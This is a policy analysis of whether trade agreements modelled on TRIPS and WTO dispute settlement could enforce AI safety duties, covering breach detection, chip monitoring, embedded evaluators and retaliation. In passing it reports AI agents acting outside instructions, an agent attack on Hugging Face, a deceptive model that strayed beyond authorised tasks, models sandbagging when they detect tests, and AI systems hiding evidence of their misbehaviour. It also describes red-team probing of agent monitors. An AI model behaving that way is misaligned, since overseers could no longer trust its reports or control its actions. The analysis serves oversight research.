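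Legislators in the sponsoring country could have the same effect. The USMCA, a trade agreement the United States, Mexico and Canada signed in November 2018, would have required at least ten years of data exclusivity for biological medicines. Democrats in the House of Representatives, whose votes the agreement needed, objected that this would keep medicine prices high. In December 2019 the three governments deleted the clause, along with a requirement to grant patents on new uses of known products.

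The basic TRIPS standards have proved more durable. Abbott argues that they have become a kind of common law, meaning shared commercial rules that governments and companies follow because everyone has come to expect them. He thinks they could outlast the WTO. Countries have written them into national laws, which Abbott calls "sticky" because changing them means reopening a bargain among many interests. Later trade agreements also repeat or refer to the TRIPS rules, and would still do so without the WTO.

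Abbott compares this with disputes over internet domain names. For 25 years, panels arranged by WIPO have decided whether someone has registered a name that infringes a trademark. Panellists are not bound by earlier decisions, but they usually follow a published summary of past views and explain when they depart from it. This has produced a fairly consistent body of rules that is not part of any one country's law.

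New trade agreements may keep intellectual property standards without requiring independent panels to settle disputes. In October 2025 the United States and Malaysia signed a trade agreement that obliges Malaysia to protect intellectual property strongly and uses the TRIPS definition of the term. If one side thinks the other has broken the agreement, it can act under its own domestic law without a panel ruling, after consulting the other where practicable. Either side can leave with 180 days' notice.

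Abbott sees possible threats to the common standards. One is an American proposal to charge patent owners a fee on their patent revenue, an area TRIPS hardly covers. Another is a ban on Chinese ownership of American patents, which would clearly conflict with TRIPS. China could cancel American patents in return, and Abbott expects that American companies would lose more than Chinese ones. The risk of retaliation therefore helps protect the patents that each country's companies hold in the other.

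His argument is a forecast, and the WTO's dispute system has been weak for only a small part of the time that TRIPS has been in force. Still, governments dropped clauses from the CPTPP and the USMCA that some of them had not yet put into practice, while they have mostly kept the TRIPS standards that they enacted years ago and that companies now rely on. A trade agreement might therefore need to keep up pressure only until countries have passed their laws and set up the offices to run them.

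AI duties might be less durable than patent rules. Patent owners lose money when a country weakens its patent law and will lobby to prevent it, whereas an AI developer would usually save money if its government repealed a testing requirement. Some developers might defend the requirement once they had paid for the staff and procedures to meet it. Independent evaluators would also want to keep it, since the tests would provide their income.

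## Can a breach be detected?

Other states could see if a government repealed its testing requirement, but they might never find out if it kept the law and a developer skipped the test. TRIPS mostly avoids this problem because patent owners look for infringements themselves and the infringing products are on sale.

### Who watches for patent breaches

A gap in a country's patent law is there for anyone to read, as the cases against India and Canada showed.

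A patent owner can usually check easily whether another company is infringing. Suppose a Swiss company suspects that a Brazilian firm is copying its medicine. It can buy a pack at a pharmacy in São Paulo and have a laboratory compare the tablets with the molecule in its patent. It can then take the pack, the receipt and the laboratory's report to court. This evidence costs almost nothing compared with the sales at stake.

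Infringement is harder to detect when a patent covers a way of making a product instead of the product itself. Two tablets can be identical even though their makers used different methods, so the proof is inside the rival's factory. Article 34 of TRIPS therefore shifts the burden of proof in certain circumstances, for instance when the product is new. Judges must then presume that the rival used the patented method unless the rival shows otherwise.

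Most breaches of AI duties would be hard to detect, like the secret use of a patented method. The evidence may be in a data centre or an unpublished test report, and the people at risk don't know to look for it. If criminals use a stolen model to empty someone's bank account, the victim has no way of learning that the developer concealed the theft, and may never have heard of the developer.

### One breach of each duty

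Suppose France has passed laws imposing all three example duties, a French developer breaks each in turn, and Japan wants to complain. These cases are invented, and the conclusions drawn from them are inferences.

**Duty (a), publication and incident reporting.** In March, hackers copy the weights of the developer's best model, and the company tells nobody.

- *Who could notice:* the company's security staff, a few executives, and perhaps the firm that rents it computers.
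- *What they would hold:* access logs and internal messages.
- *What Japan could prove:* very little about the theft, unless an employee talked, the model turned up somewhere, or Japan was willing to reveal its own intelligence. If the company had also failed to publish a safety framework, Japan could prove that by looking at its website.

A reporting duty does not help until someone notices the incident, and sometimes the company itself doesn't know about it. In the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Сизов (2026) notes that every week or two from late August to mid-October 2026, the press exposed AI agents acting outside their instructions. Two of the linked reports concern OpenAI agents that acted on the internet without the company's knowledge.

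**Duty (b), outside testing before release.** In June the developer releases a new model without the required test.

- *Who could notice:* the French regulator, and any evaluator who expected to do the work.
- *What they would hold:* the release date and the absence of a test record.
- *What Japan could prove:* that there was no test, if the agreement required a dated record signed by the evaluator. This would be almost as simple as the case over Canada's patent terms.

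Such records already exist for some models. METR, an American nonprofit, keeps a dated public list called *Updates*, which includes summaries of tests it ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. Japan would have a much weaker case, however, if the French developer had arranged a superficial test. Japan could buy access to the model and test it again, but a dangerous result in August would not prove that a competent evaluator should have found the danger in May.

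A developer would breach **duty (c), notification of large training runs**, if it used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model without telling the regulator. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, 30,000 chips would need about 116 days. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the site would draw 42 megawatts throughout.

- *Who could notice:* the chip seller, the electricity supplier, the data centre's owner and the engineers.
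- *What they would hold:* invoices, power records and logs of the computing jobs.
- *What Japan could prove:* that a large data centre was running. It could not tell from satellite pictures whether the chips were training one model, training twelve models a twelfth of the size, or answering customers' questions.

Even if Japan could prove that the company broke the rules, it would also have to show that the French regulator knew of the breach and ignored it, or hardly looked, because the agreement binds France. The United States failed on a similar point in its complaint about China's enforcement, although American companies could at least buy and count counterfeit DVDs.

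### Models that stay inside the company

A border check begins when somebody offers a product for sale. A developer can train a model, use it for months to write software or do research, and never sell it, so regulators in foreign markets have nothing to inspect during that time.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards for alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

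OpenAI's tests produced evidence of the model's faults, but customs officers and market regulators abroad played no part in this and had no import to examine. A less careful developer with the same results could have said nothing and used the model in its own offices without breaking duty (b), which applies only to a release.

Internal models can also harm outsiders. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught this, because the incident occurred much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their overseers, also warns that a misaligned model could interfere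 with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on how the company supervises a model, such as whether it monitors every use, and testers who see only the model learn little about that supervision.

Companies can let outsiders examine internal models if they choose. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR intends to repeat the assessment periodically instead of waiting for model releases. But the public version could include a company's non-public information only with that company's approval.

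A trade agreement could extend duty (b) to internal use and make a developer's foreign sales depend on compliance. Losing those sales would still hurt the developer, but proof of a breach would have to come from inside the company or from its computers.

### Following the chips

Most plans for verifying limits on AI start with the hardware, because frontier training needs so many advanced chips. These plans have three steps, each with weaknesses.

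1. A registry records who owns each chip and where it is. Chip makers report their sales, and owners report moves and resales. Smuggled chips never enter the registry, and chips sold before it began may be hard to trace. One proposed check is for a trusted computer to send the chip a message and time the reply. A signal in glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The test can show that a chip sold to a Dutch company is not in Singapore, but it could still be in Germany. It also fails if someone has copied the secret code that identifies the chip.

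2. Data centres report what they have and who uses it. Under the plan of Trager and colleagues, a site would need a licence if it had more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The French developer could instead spread its run over 31 sites with 999 chips each. Training would be slower, because the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data, but no single site would need a licence. MIRI's draft treaty would cover any group of more than 16 chips, which would make this trick harder but leave inspectors with far more sites to visit.

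3. Inspectors check what the chips did. Shavit (2023) published an early design for this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a record of the data, code and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would repeat short stretches of the training to see whether the record really produced weights with those fingerprints. If it did, the inspector could work out how much computing the run had used. The method depends on the registry, because an inspector learns nothing from a chip nobody knows about.

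Later work has added more ways to check but has not removed the main difficulties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A developer would have to defeat several of these at once to hide a large run. But many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested against attack.

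In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) list verifying chip locations, computing workloads and training records among the unsolved problems. They call many of the tools they discuss hypothetical and do not claim that anyone can build them. They also warn that hardware monitoring could expose legitimate chip users to unreasonable surveillance.

It is hard to tell whether chips are training a model or serving customers, and changes in training have made it harder. Developers now often have a model attempt many tasks and adjust it according to the results. During the attempts, the chips generate text much as they do for paying customers, so it may not be possible to tell the two apart from a record of power use.

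These methods suit duty (c) best, because checking it only requires knowing whether a run was larger than the threshold. Counting operations doesn't reveal a concealed theft or show how carefully an evaluator tested the finished model.

### What a passed test proves

Outside groups were testing AI models before anyone proposed trade rules for AI. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Outside groups tested GPT-5 for deception and for abilities such as working autonomously for long periods, planning laboratory experiments and carrying out cyberattacks. In these tests, the company gives the evaluator access to the model, the evaluator sets tasks and tries to elicit the model's best performance, and the two discuss what the results mean for the release.

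The WTO's judges had all the relevant facts in the text of the Canadian statute, but an evaluator sees only a sample of what a model can do. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, the chance that it fails all 50 attempts in a test is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. With 150 attempts the chance falls to about 5%, but the model might still succeed with a different prompt, better tools or further training.

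This calculation assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. According to Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, and even full access to their weights and training logs does not solve this. Rost compares them with COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its method is a trade secret, but a trained statistician could assess it if it were disclosed. A law requiring disclosure would therefore restore oversight of COMPAS, but would do much less for a model that recognises tests. Rost was the only person to rate the study's six oversight systems, and offers the pattern as a hypothesis.

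A model may pass a test for a dangerous ability for at least three reasons: it lacks the ability, the evaluator failed to bring it out, or the model detected the test and performed below its ability. A failed test is stronger evidence, because an evaluator who gets a model to write a working cyberattack has shown that the model can do it. Japan could use that result to show that a French model was dangerous, but a pass would not let France prove that the model was safe.

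A complaint that a test was inadequate would also need an agreed standard for such tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of auditing is ahead of the science. Companies don't make structured claims about risk that outsiders can clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught their models to do well on those tests.

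Experts who see the private evidence can disagree with a company. Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 report that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the report using non-public materials and did not think it adequately supported that conclusion. If informed parties can differ this much over a written argument, a trade panel of lawyers would find it hard to rule that a national regulator had accepted a bad test.

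Negotiators could borrow from Article 34 of TRIPS and include a presumption that no test took place unless the host state produced the evaluator's record. The complaining state would then not have to prove what happened inside a foreign company. This would help detect missing tests, but it would not show whether a test was done well.

### Employees who report violations

Defectors revealed the Soviet weapons programme, and a developer's employees may likewise know about things that leave no trace outside the company, such as an order to hide an incident. Most plans would have employees report to the national regulator, but in a dispute between states the regulator's own conduct may be the issue. An employee of the French developer could give the French authorities documents about the stolen weights and see nothing happen. Giving the same documents to Japan might break trade-secret or even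 espionage law. An agreement could reduce this risk by letting employees report to an international secretariat and requiring every member to protect those who do. The secretariat would still have to check each report, because an employee can be mistaken or hold a grudge.

Whistleblowing also works only if people see what happens. As AI agents take on more of a developer's research, fewer employees may witness a given incident, and investigators will depend more on automatic records. In an October 2026 article, METR warns that AI systems are beginning to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. It recommends that companies protect the tools that record what their systems do as carefully as critical security equipment.

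### Evaluators who work inside the company

Resident evaluators could see internal models, read the records and talk to employees. Two leading developers began to admit them in late 2026.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would let outsiders examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Сизов reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

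Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

Anthropic compared METR's researchers to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. But bank examiners are public officials with a legal right to inspect a bank's records, while METR's researchers are there because Anthropic agreed to it.

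OpenAI followed in November with agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, explains its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves each staff member and pays for the computing, but does not pay Transluce.

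Transluce controls what its report says, with two restrictions. OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. The second restriction keeps foreign governments from seeing results on the models that a border check would miss. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company but is not a public authority.

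The four groups work under different terms. Six people from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months and look for attempts by models to undermine human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI agreed to let them publicly explain the limits on their work. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts them, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale think these limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

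OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the programme a retreat from that promise, but welcomes it because nobody had forced OpenAI to admit evaluators.

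Even with limited access, researchers have found faults that outsiders would probably have missed. According to METR, one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A later three-week exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research, also found new weaknesses.

### What the public may read

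An evaluator can learn a great deal that it cannot pass on. In November 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the narrow categories announced in October allowed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the missing details could help other developers move faster. The evaluators could still freely publish their main conclusions about risk, and they described the important redactions in general terms.

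A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. White (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's finding that its models were improving at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks. But it refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and it accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. A foreign government seeking such information in a trade dispute might also be refused.

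The difference between public and private evidence can matter when a duty depends on a threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The estimates were uncertain, so none of this shows that Anthropic lied, but someone who read only the public report could not have known how close the figure was to 2.

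Evaluators also depend on what the company tells them. For a 2025 review, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. A company could mislead METR by choosing what to supply, although an evaluator working inside the company with free access to its files would be harder to fool. Holding such material also makes an evaluator a target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, but believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

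An agreement could let evaluators show their full findings to the host country's regulator and to a small group of officials from other members, who would have to keep them secret. This would adapt Transluce's arrangement with the OpenAI board committee, but the findings would go to public authorities. The host country would have to accept that foreign officials might see its companies' most valuable secrets.

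### How the duties compare

The ranking below is an inference from these examples and from the methods available in December 2026. Duty (a) appears twice because publication is the easiest item for a foreign party to check and incident reporting is the hardest. Duty (b) ranks ahead of duty (c) because a signed test record needs no new technology. If chip monitoring becomes reliable, those two could switch places, since counting operations would be easier for inspectors than judging the quality of a test.

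| Rank | Duty | What a foreign party could check | What would probably stay hidden | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (a) Publishing a safety framework | The document and its date | Whether the company follows it | Resident evaluators with a right to publish |
| 2 | (b) Outside testing before release | The release date and the evaluator's signed record | A weak test, missed abilities, and models used only internally | Agreed test standards, and a presumption that a test without a record did not happen |
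| 3 | (c) Notification of large training runs | Chip sales, large data centres and power use | Which models the chips trained, and with how many operations | A chip registry and reliable checks on workloads |
| 4 | (a) Reporting serious incidents | Incidents with victims outside the company | Thefts and failures that only insiders know about, or that nobody has noticed | Protection for employees, and secure records of what AI systems do |

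## Are trade disputes strong and fast enough?

Suppose Japan has evidence that a French developer released a model without the required test, and that the French regulator knew and did nothing. Under an agreement modeled on TRIPS, Japan would bring a case against France. The case could take years, and France could escape any penalty by enforcing its law properly before the final deadline.

### From complaint to retaliation

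The Cato Institute's *Trade Justice Delayed Trade Justice Denied* compares the WTO's legal time limits for disputes with how long disputes took, using figures up to 2019. The table combines those figures with the rules on retaliation.

| Stage | What happens | Time the rules allow | Time in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | The two governments try to settle | 60 days before the complainant can ask for a panel | Often longer, if talks seem useful |
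| Choosing the panel | The director-general appoints the panellists if the governments cannot agree | About a month | Often several months |
| Panel | Written arguments, usually two hearings, and a report | Nine months from the panel's creation | 226–455 days in the first ten cases, 365–1,117 days in the ten latest |
| Appeal | The Appellate Body reviews points of law | 60 days, or 90 at most | 117–170 days in ten cases from 2015 onwards |
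| Compliance | The losing state changes its law or practice | A "reasonable period", normally up to 15 months | 11.5 months on average when an arbitrator set it |
| Retaliation | A panel checks compliance if the two sides disagree, and arbitrators set the amount | 90 days and 60 days | Often more than a year altogether |

South Korea complained about American duties on its washing machines in August 2013. The deadline for the United States to comply passed in December 2017, more than four years later.

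Many WTO disputes never produce a panel report. WITA (2026), a Washington trade association, counts 631 requests for consultations from 1995 to 2024, but only 376 panels and 297 panel reports. The WTO's *Resolving disputes* (2015) calls the organisation's dispute system one of the fastest in the world. That may well be true among international courts, but a developer can release several models while a single panel is at work.

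A state that loses a WTO dispute must stop breaking the rules by the end of the compliance period, but it owes nothing for the harm done before then. The Cato Institute says that this can give a government a "free pass" of three years or more. A WTO panel also can't order a state to stop while the case is pending, even though TRIPS requires national judges to have that power over companies accused of infringing patents.

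### What the winner may withdraw

If the losing state still does not comply, the winner can retaliate, but only up to the value of the trade it is losing, and the amounts have sometimes been tiny. According to *Ablauf des WTO-Streitbeilegungsverfahrens*, a flow chart from Austria's chamber of commerce (WKO), the winner should start in the sector where the violation occurred. If that is impractical or ineffective, it can turn to other sectors and then to other WTO agreements.

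A 1998 American law let many bars, restaurants and shops play music from radio and television without paying the copyright owners. The European Communities complained, and in 2000 a panel found that the main exemption violated TRIPS. Arbitrators put the European loss at €1,219,900 a year, counting only the royalties that European owners could realistically have collected. The United States paid $3.3 million to cover three years and kept the law. More than twenty years after the ruling, it was still giving the WTO status reports on the case.

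Ecuador won a case against Europe's import rules for bananas and asked to retaliate by $450 million a year. In 2000 arbitrators allowed $201.6 million, based on their estimate of what Ecuador would have earned under lawful rules. Ecuador bought a lot of machinery and materials from Europe, and tariffs on those goods would have harmed its own producers, so the arbitrators let it suspend some intellectual property rights, including those of European record companies. Ecuador never suspended them, and in 2001 it reached a deal with Europe on access for its bananas. The United States had already retaliated against Europe in the same dispute, so it is hard to know how much Ecuador's threat contributed to the deal.

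The gap between claim and award was widest for Antigua and Barbuda, which complained in 2003 about American laws against online gambling. It claimed losses of $3.4 billion a year, while the United States suggested $500,000. In 2007 the arbitrators settled on $21 million, largely because they assumed the United States could have complied by opening only its market for online bets on horse races. The WTO authorised Antigua to suspend American intellectual property rights in January 2013, almost ten years after the complaint. Antigua has not done so, and the United States has not opened its market.

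Retaliation works better when the winner is a large economy. In 1997 the European Communities began a dispute over an American tax break for exporters, and in 2002 arbitrators allowed them to retaliate by about $4 billion a year. Europe began raising tariffs in March 2004, and Congress repealed the tax break that October.

A small country could threaten an AI company by suspending its intellectual property rights, because developers' most valuable assets include copyrights and trade secrets. This could work even if the country bought too little from the company's home country for tariffs to matter. But if the country stopped protecting the secrecy of a model's weights, the penalty could help spread a model that other states feared. An AI agreement would have to limit retaliation to safer targets, such as the copyright in ordinary software, and exclude weights and security information.

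### The value of a skipped test

Retaliation in a trade dispute must match the value of the trade lost. This rule suits disputes over banana import bans or unpaid royalties better than a dispute over a skipped safety test, where the main harm is a risk and is hard to measure as lost trade.

Suppose the French developer gained a month by skipping its test and took $10 million in sales from a Japanese competitor. An arbitrator could count those sales, at least if France still tolerated skipped tests after its deadline. But Japan is more worried that criminals will use the model for an attack that costs $20 billion.

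- If the chance of the attack is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $200 million.
- If it is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $20 million.
- If it is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $200,000.

Experts could honestly disagree across that range, and each government would choose the figure that suited it. An arbitrator might also refuse to count the risk. In 2004, arbitrators in a dispute over an American anti-dumping law of 1916 refused to count the law's deterrent effect on European companies because they considered any estimate too speculative. If no attack had happened by the time of the ruling, Japan would face the same objection.

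WTO law already makes an exception for prohibited export subsidies, where countermeasures only have to be "appropriate". In the American tax break case, the arbitrators based the $4 billion on the size of the subsidy instead of on Europe's lost sales. Negotiators could similarly base the penalty for a skipped test on what the developer gained, or fix it in advance, for instance at 2% of the developer's annual sales in the complaining country. With a fixed percentage, arbitrators would need a sales figure but no estimate of the danger. But the percentage would be the same for a chatbot that plans holidays as for a model that can design pathogens, unless the agreement also varied it by class of risk.

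### Appeals that nobody can hear

A losing state can now block even a modest award. Under WTO rules, a panel report is not binding until the members adopt it, and they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending. Since December 2019, the WTO has had too few judges to hear appeals. A state that loses before a panel can still appeal "into the void", as trade lawyers call it, and leave the case unresolved indefinitely.

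In late September 2026, the United States blocked WTO members for the 100th time from starting to select new Appellate Body judges (Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). By 24 November it had done so 102 times, and 132 members supported the proposal it blocked. The United States contends that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and says it has identified 56 examples between 2000 and 2019 (WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026).

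The United States has also appealed a panel report to the WTO's Appellate Body, which currently cannot hear appeals. The January 2026 report concerned US tax credits, and the appeal disappointed China, according to the WTO's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*.

Some World Trade Organization members have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators, whose decisions are binding. Their agreement, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), began in 2020. The European Union, China, Japan, Canada and Brazil belong to it, but the United States does not. Its first appeal concerned Colombian duties on frozen chips from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. The European Commission reports that Colombia has since removed all of those duties, which had affected 85% of the European Union's frozen chip exports to Colombia.

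A complaint about a Chinese AI developer could therefore end in a binding ruling if the complainant also belonged to the MPIA. A complaint about an American developer could do so only if the American government allowed it, as it sometimes does. Around the end of 2025, WTO members authorised the European Union to retaliate in a dispute over American duties on Spanish olives, in which the United States had not blocked the ruling by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body. But governments are less likely to accept a loss over a technology they consider vital.

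Other states have tried to discourage appeals into the void. Since 2021, EU law has allowed the bloc to retaliate against a country that blocks a case with such an appeal, even without a final WTO ruling. In October 2026, WTO members discussed whether to make panel reports final, which would solve the problem by eliminating appeals. The WTO's General Council met that month but made no decision on reform (Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

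Governments still find the WTO dispute system useful. They filed more complaints in 2025 than in any year since 2019, according to IELP Blog's *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019*. A complaint costs little, attracts attention and may start negotiations. However, even final rulings do not guarantee compliance. Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026) points out that the agenda for the October 2026 disputes meeting listed eight rulings that the losing members had still not carried out.

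### Two patent disputes between Europe and China

The most recent TRIPS disputes give a fairer picture of the system, because the European Union and China both accept the MPIA. These disputes concern standard-essential patents, which cover technology needed to meet a common standard such as 5G. Patent owners usually promise to license these patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, but they often disagree with the companies that use them about the price.

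In the first dispute, DS611, the European Union objected to Chinese court injunctions that stopped patent owners from suing in other countries. If a European company sued a Chinese phone maker in Germany over a German patent, a Chinese court could order the European company to drop the case or pay heavy fines. Dacheng's *EU v China* recounts that the EU asked for consultations in February 2022 and the WTO set up a panel in January 2023.

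The panel rejected several European claims. Three arbitrators reversed parts of its ruling on 21 July 2025 (Kanth, *In new twist, WTO overturns panel ruling in EU-China IP dispute*, 2025). They found that China had an unwritten policy of issuing such injunctions, and that the policy violated TRIPS by restricting the use of patents other members had granted. China had 90 days to comply (Rouse, *Chinese SEP Practices Under WTO Challenge*, 2025).

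China's highest court issued a notice withdrawing the policy on 23 September, within the deadline. EU Reporter's *Following WTO ruling favourable to EU, China announces withdrawal* (2026) reprints a statement in which the European Commission welcomed the withdrawal but promised to keep watching, because the policy had never been written down. According to ip fray's *China withdrew antisuit policy ‘to the extent that it ever existed’* (2026), the court did not admit that the policy had existed. C4IP, an American group that campaigns for patent owners, questions in its *2026 China WTO Compliance Report* (2026) whether the notice binds lower courts. It also cites the American government's finding that Chinese courts had issued no anti-suit injunctions in recent years. The injunctions may have stopped before the ruling, so it is hard to say how much the ruling changed.

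The case does suggest that it may be easier to prove a practice that no statute contains. The United States had failed to show that China's piracy thresholds were too lenient in the Chinese market, but the European Union persuaded the arbitrators that an unwritten policy existed. Court decisions are official records, and a series of them can reveal a pattern. If an AI agreement required regulators to publish reasoned decisions on each test, another state could build a similar case that a regulator routinely accepted inadequate tests.

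A bold ruling can also make states wary of the next agreement. According to C4IP's summary, the award requires members to apply TRIPS without frustrating other members' patent systems. South Centre's *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026) argues that the award departs significantly from earlier readings of TRIPS and threatens national autonomy. The United States makes a similar complaint about the Appellate Body. Governments that host AI developers would probably want a narrow text, which would make the duties easier to get around.

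The second dispute, DS632, concerns Chinese courts that set worldwide patent licence terms without the consent of both companies. In 2023, for example, a court in Chongqing set terms for the phone maker Oppo to use Nokia's patents worldwide, over Nokia's objection. The European Union requested consultations in January 2025. China blocked the EU's first request for a panel, but a state cannot in practice block the second (The Express Tribune's *WTO to examine EU complaint over China high-tech patents*). The WTO established the panel on 19 March 2026 and appointed its members in July, eighteen months after the complaint. If the panel takes as long as those in the Cato Institute's sample of recent cases, it will report between March 2027 and April 2029.

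Chinese courts have kept setting global licence terms in the meantime. In spring 2026, courts in England, China and Germany ruled on global licence terms between Samsung and the Chinese company ZTE within two days of each other. The English court held that Samsung owed $392 million, while the Munich court calculated $640 million, according to WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026). The companies cannot wait for the WTO, because they need to know what to pay for phones they are already selling.

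The complaint could also backfire on the European Union. Wolters Kluwer's *Questions for DG Trade as DS632 heads to a WTO Panel* argues that German courts achieve something similar when they ban a company's products unless it takes a worldwide licence. A government that complained about weak AI tests abroad would likewise have to expect questions about its own, which might make it reluctant to complain but could also lead it to improve its tests first.

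### Enforcement under each country's own law

Some governments now write trade agreements that leave out independent judges. The 2020 economic agreement between the United States and China relies on talks between officials. The October 2025 agreement between the United States and Malaysia has even less procedure. Under its Article 7.4, which Abbott reproduces, each side decides for itself whether a breach has occurred and acts under its own law.

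Article 7.4 also leaves each side free, within its own law, to impose extra tariffs against unfair trade, sudden increases in imports or threats to its economic or national security. Article 7.5 allows withdrawal on 180 days' notice.

In late 2025, Abbott did not yet know whether the US government would submit such agreements to Congress, and he thought it might take some time to understand how these articles would work. Malaysia kept its right to bring most complaints to the WTO, but Abbott sees some tension between that right and an article that makes domestic law the standard.

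This design's one real advantage for an AI duty would be speed. If Malaysia hosted a developer that skipped a test, the United States could investigate and impose a tariff as quickly as its own law permitted. But the same clause would give Malaysia little power over an American developer, because a Malaysian tariff would hardly affect the American economy. Without a neutral panel to settle disputes, the stronger government would in practice decide what counted as a proper test.

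Six months' notice of withdrawal is not unusually short for an AI agreement, since Finke would allow four months in extraordinary circumstances. But a country could give notice when its developer began training a dangerous model and be free of the duty by the time the model was ready. The remaining members would therefore need a plan for responding in time.

In its current dispute with Brazil, the United States has imposed additional duties of 25% and 12.5% on Brazilian products, with some exemptions. It did so after two investigations under Section 301, a US law that Congress extended to intellectual property in 1984. Brazil asked for a WTO panel in November 2026, and the United States blocked the first request. Brazil can get a panel by asking again. If it wins, the United States can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot currently hear cases, and the duties can stay in place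 throughout.

### A faster procedure aimed at single factories

The strongest counterexample is the USMCA's rapid-response labour mechanism, which lets the United States act against a single Mexican factory whose workers cannot freely organise or bargain. American Democrats secured it when the United States, Mexico and Canada revised the agreement in December 2019, along with the deletion of the data exclusivity clause for biological medicines. Canada has a similar arrangement with Mexico.

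1. A worker, a union or anyone else can send a petition to the American government, which has 30 days to decide whether there is enough credible evidence.
2. The United States asks Mexico to review the factory, and Mexico has 45 days to do so. Meanwhile American customs can delay the final settlement of duties on the factory's goods, so the importer does not know how much it will have to pay.
3. If Mexico finds a violation, the two governments have 10 days to agree on a remedy and a date for completing it.
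4. If they disagree, a panel of three can ask to inspect the factory. It should rule within about 30 days of the visit.
5. If the panel confirms the violation, the United States can withdraw the factory's tariff benefits or impose a penalty on its goods. It can refuse entry to the goods of repeat offenders.

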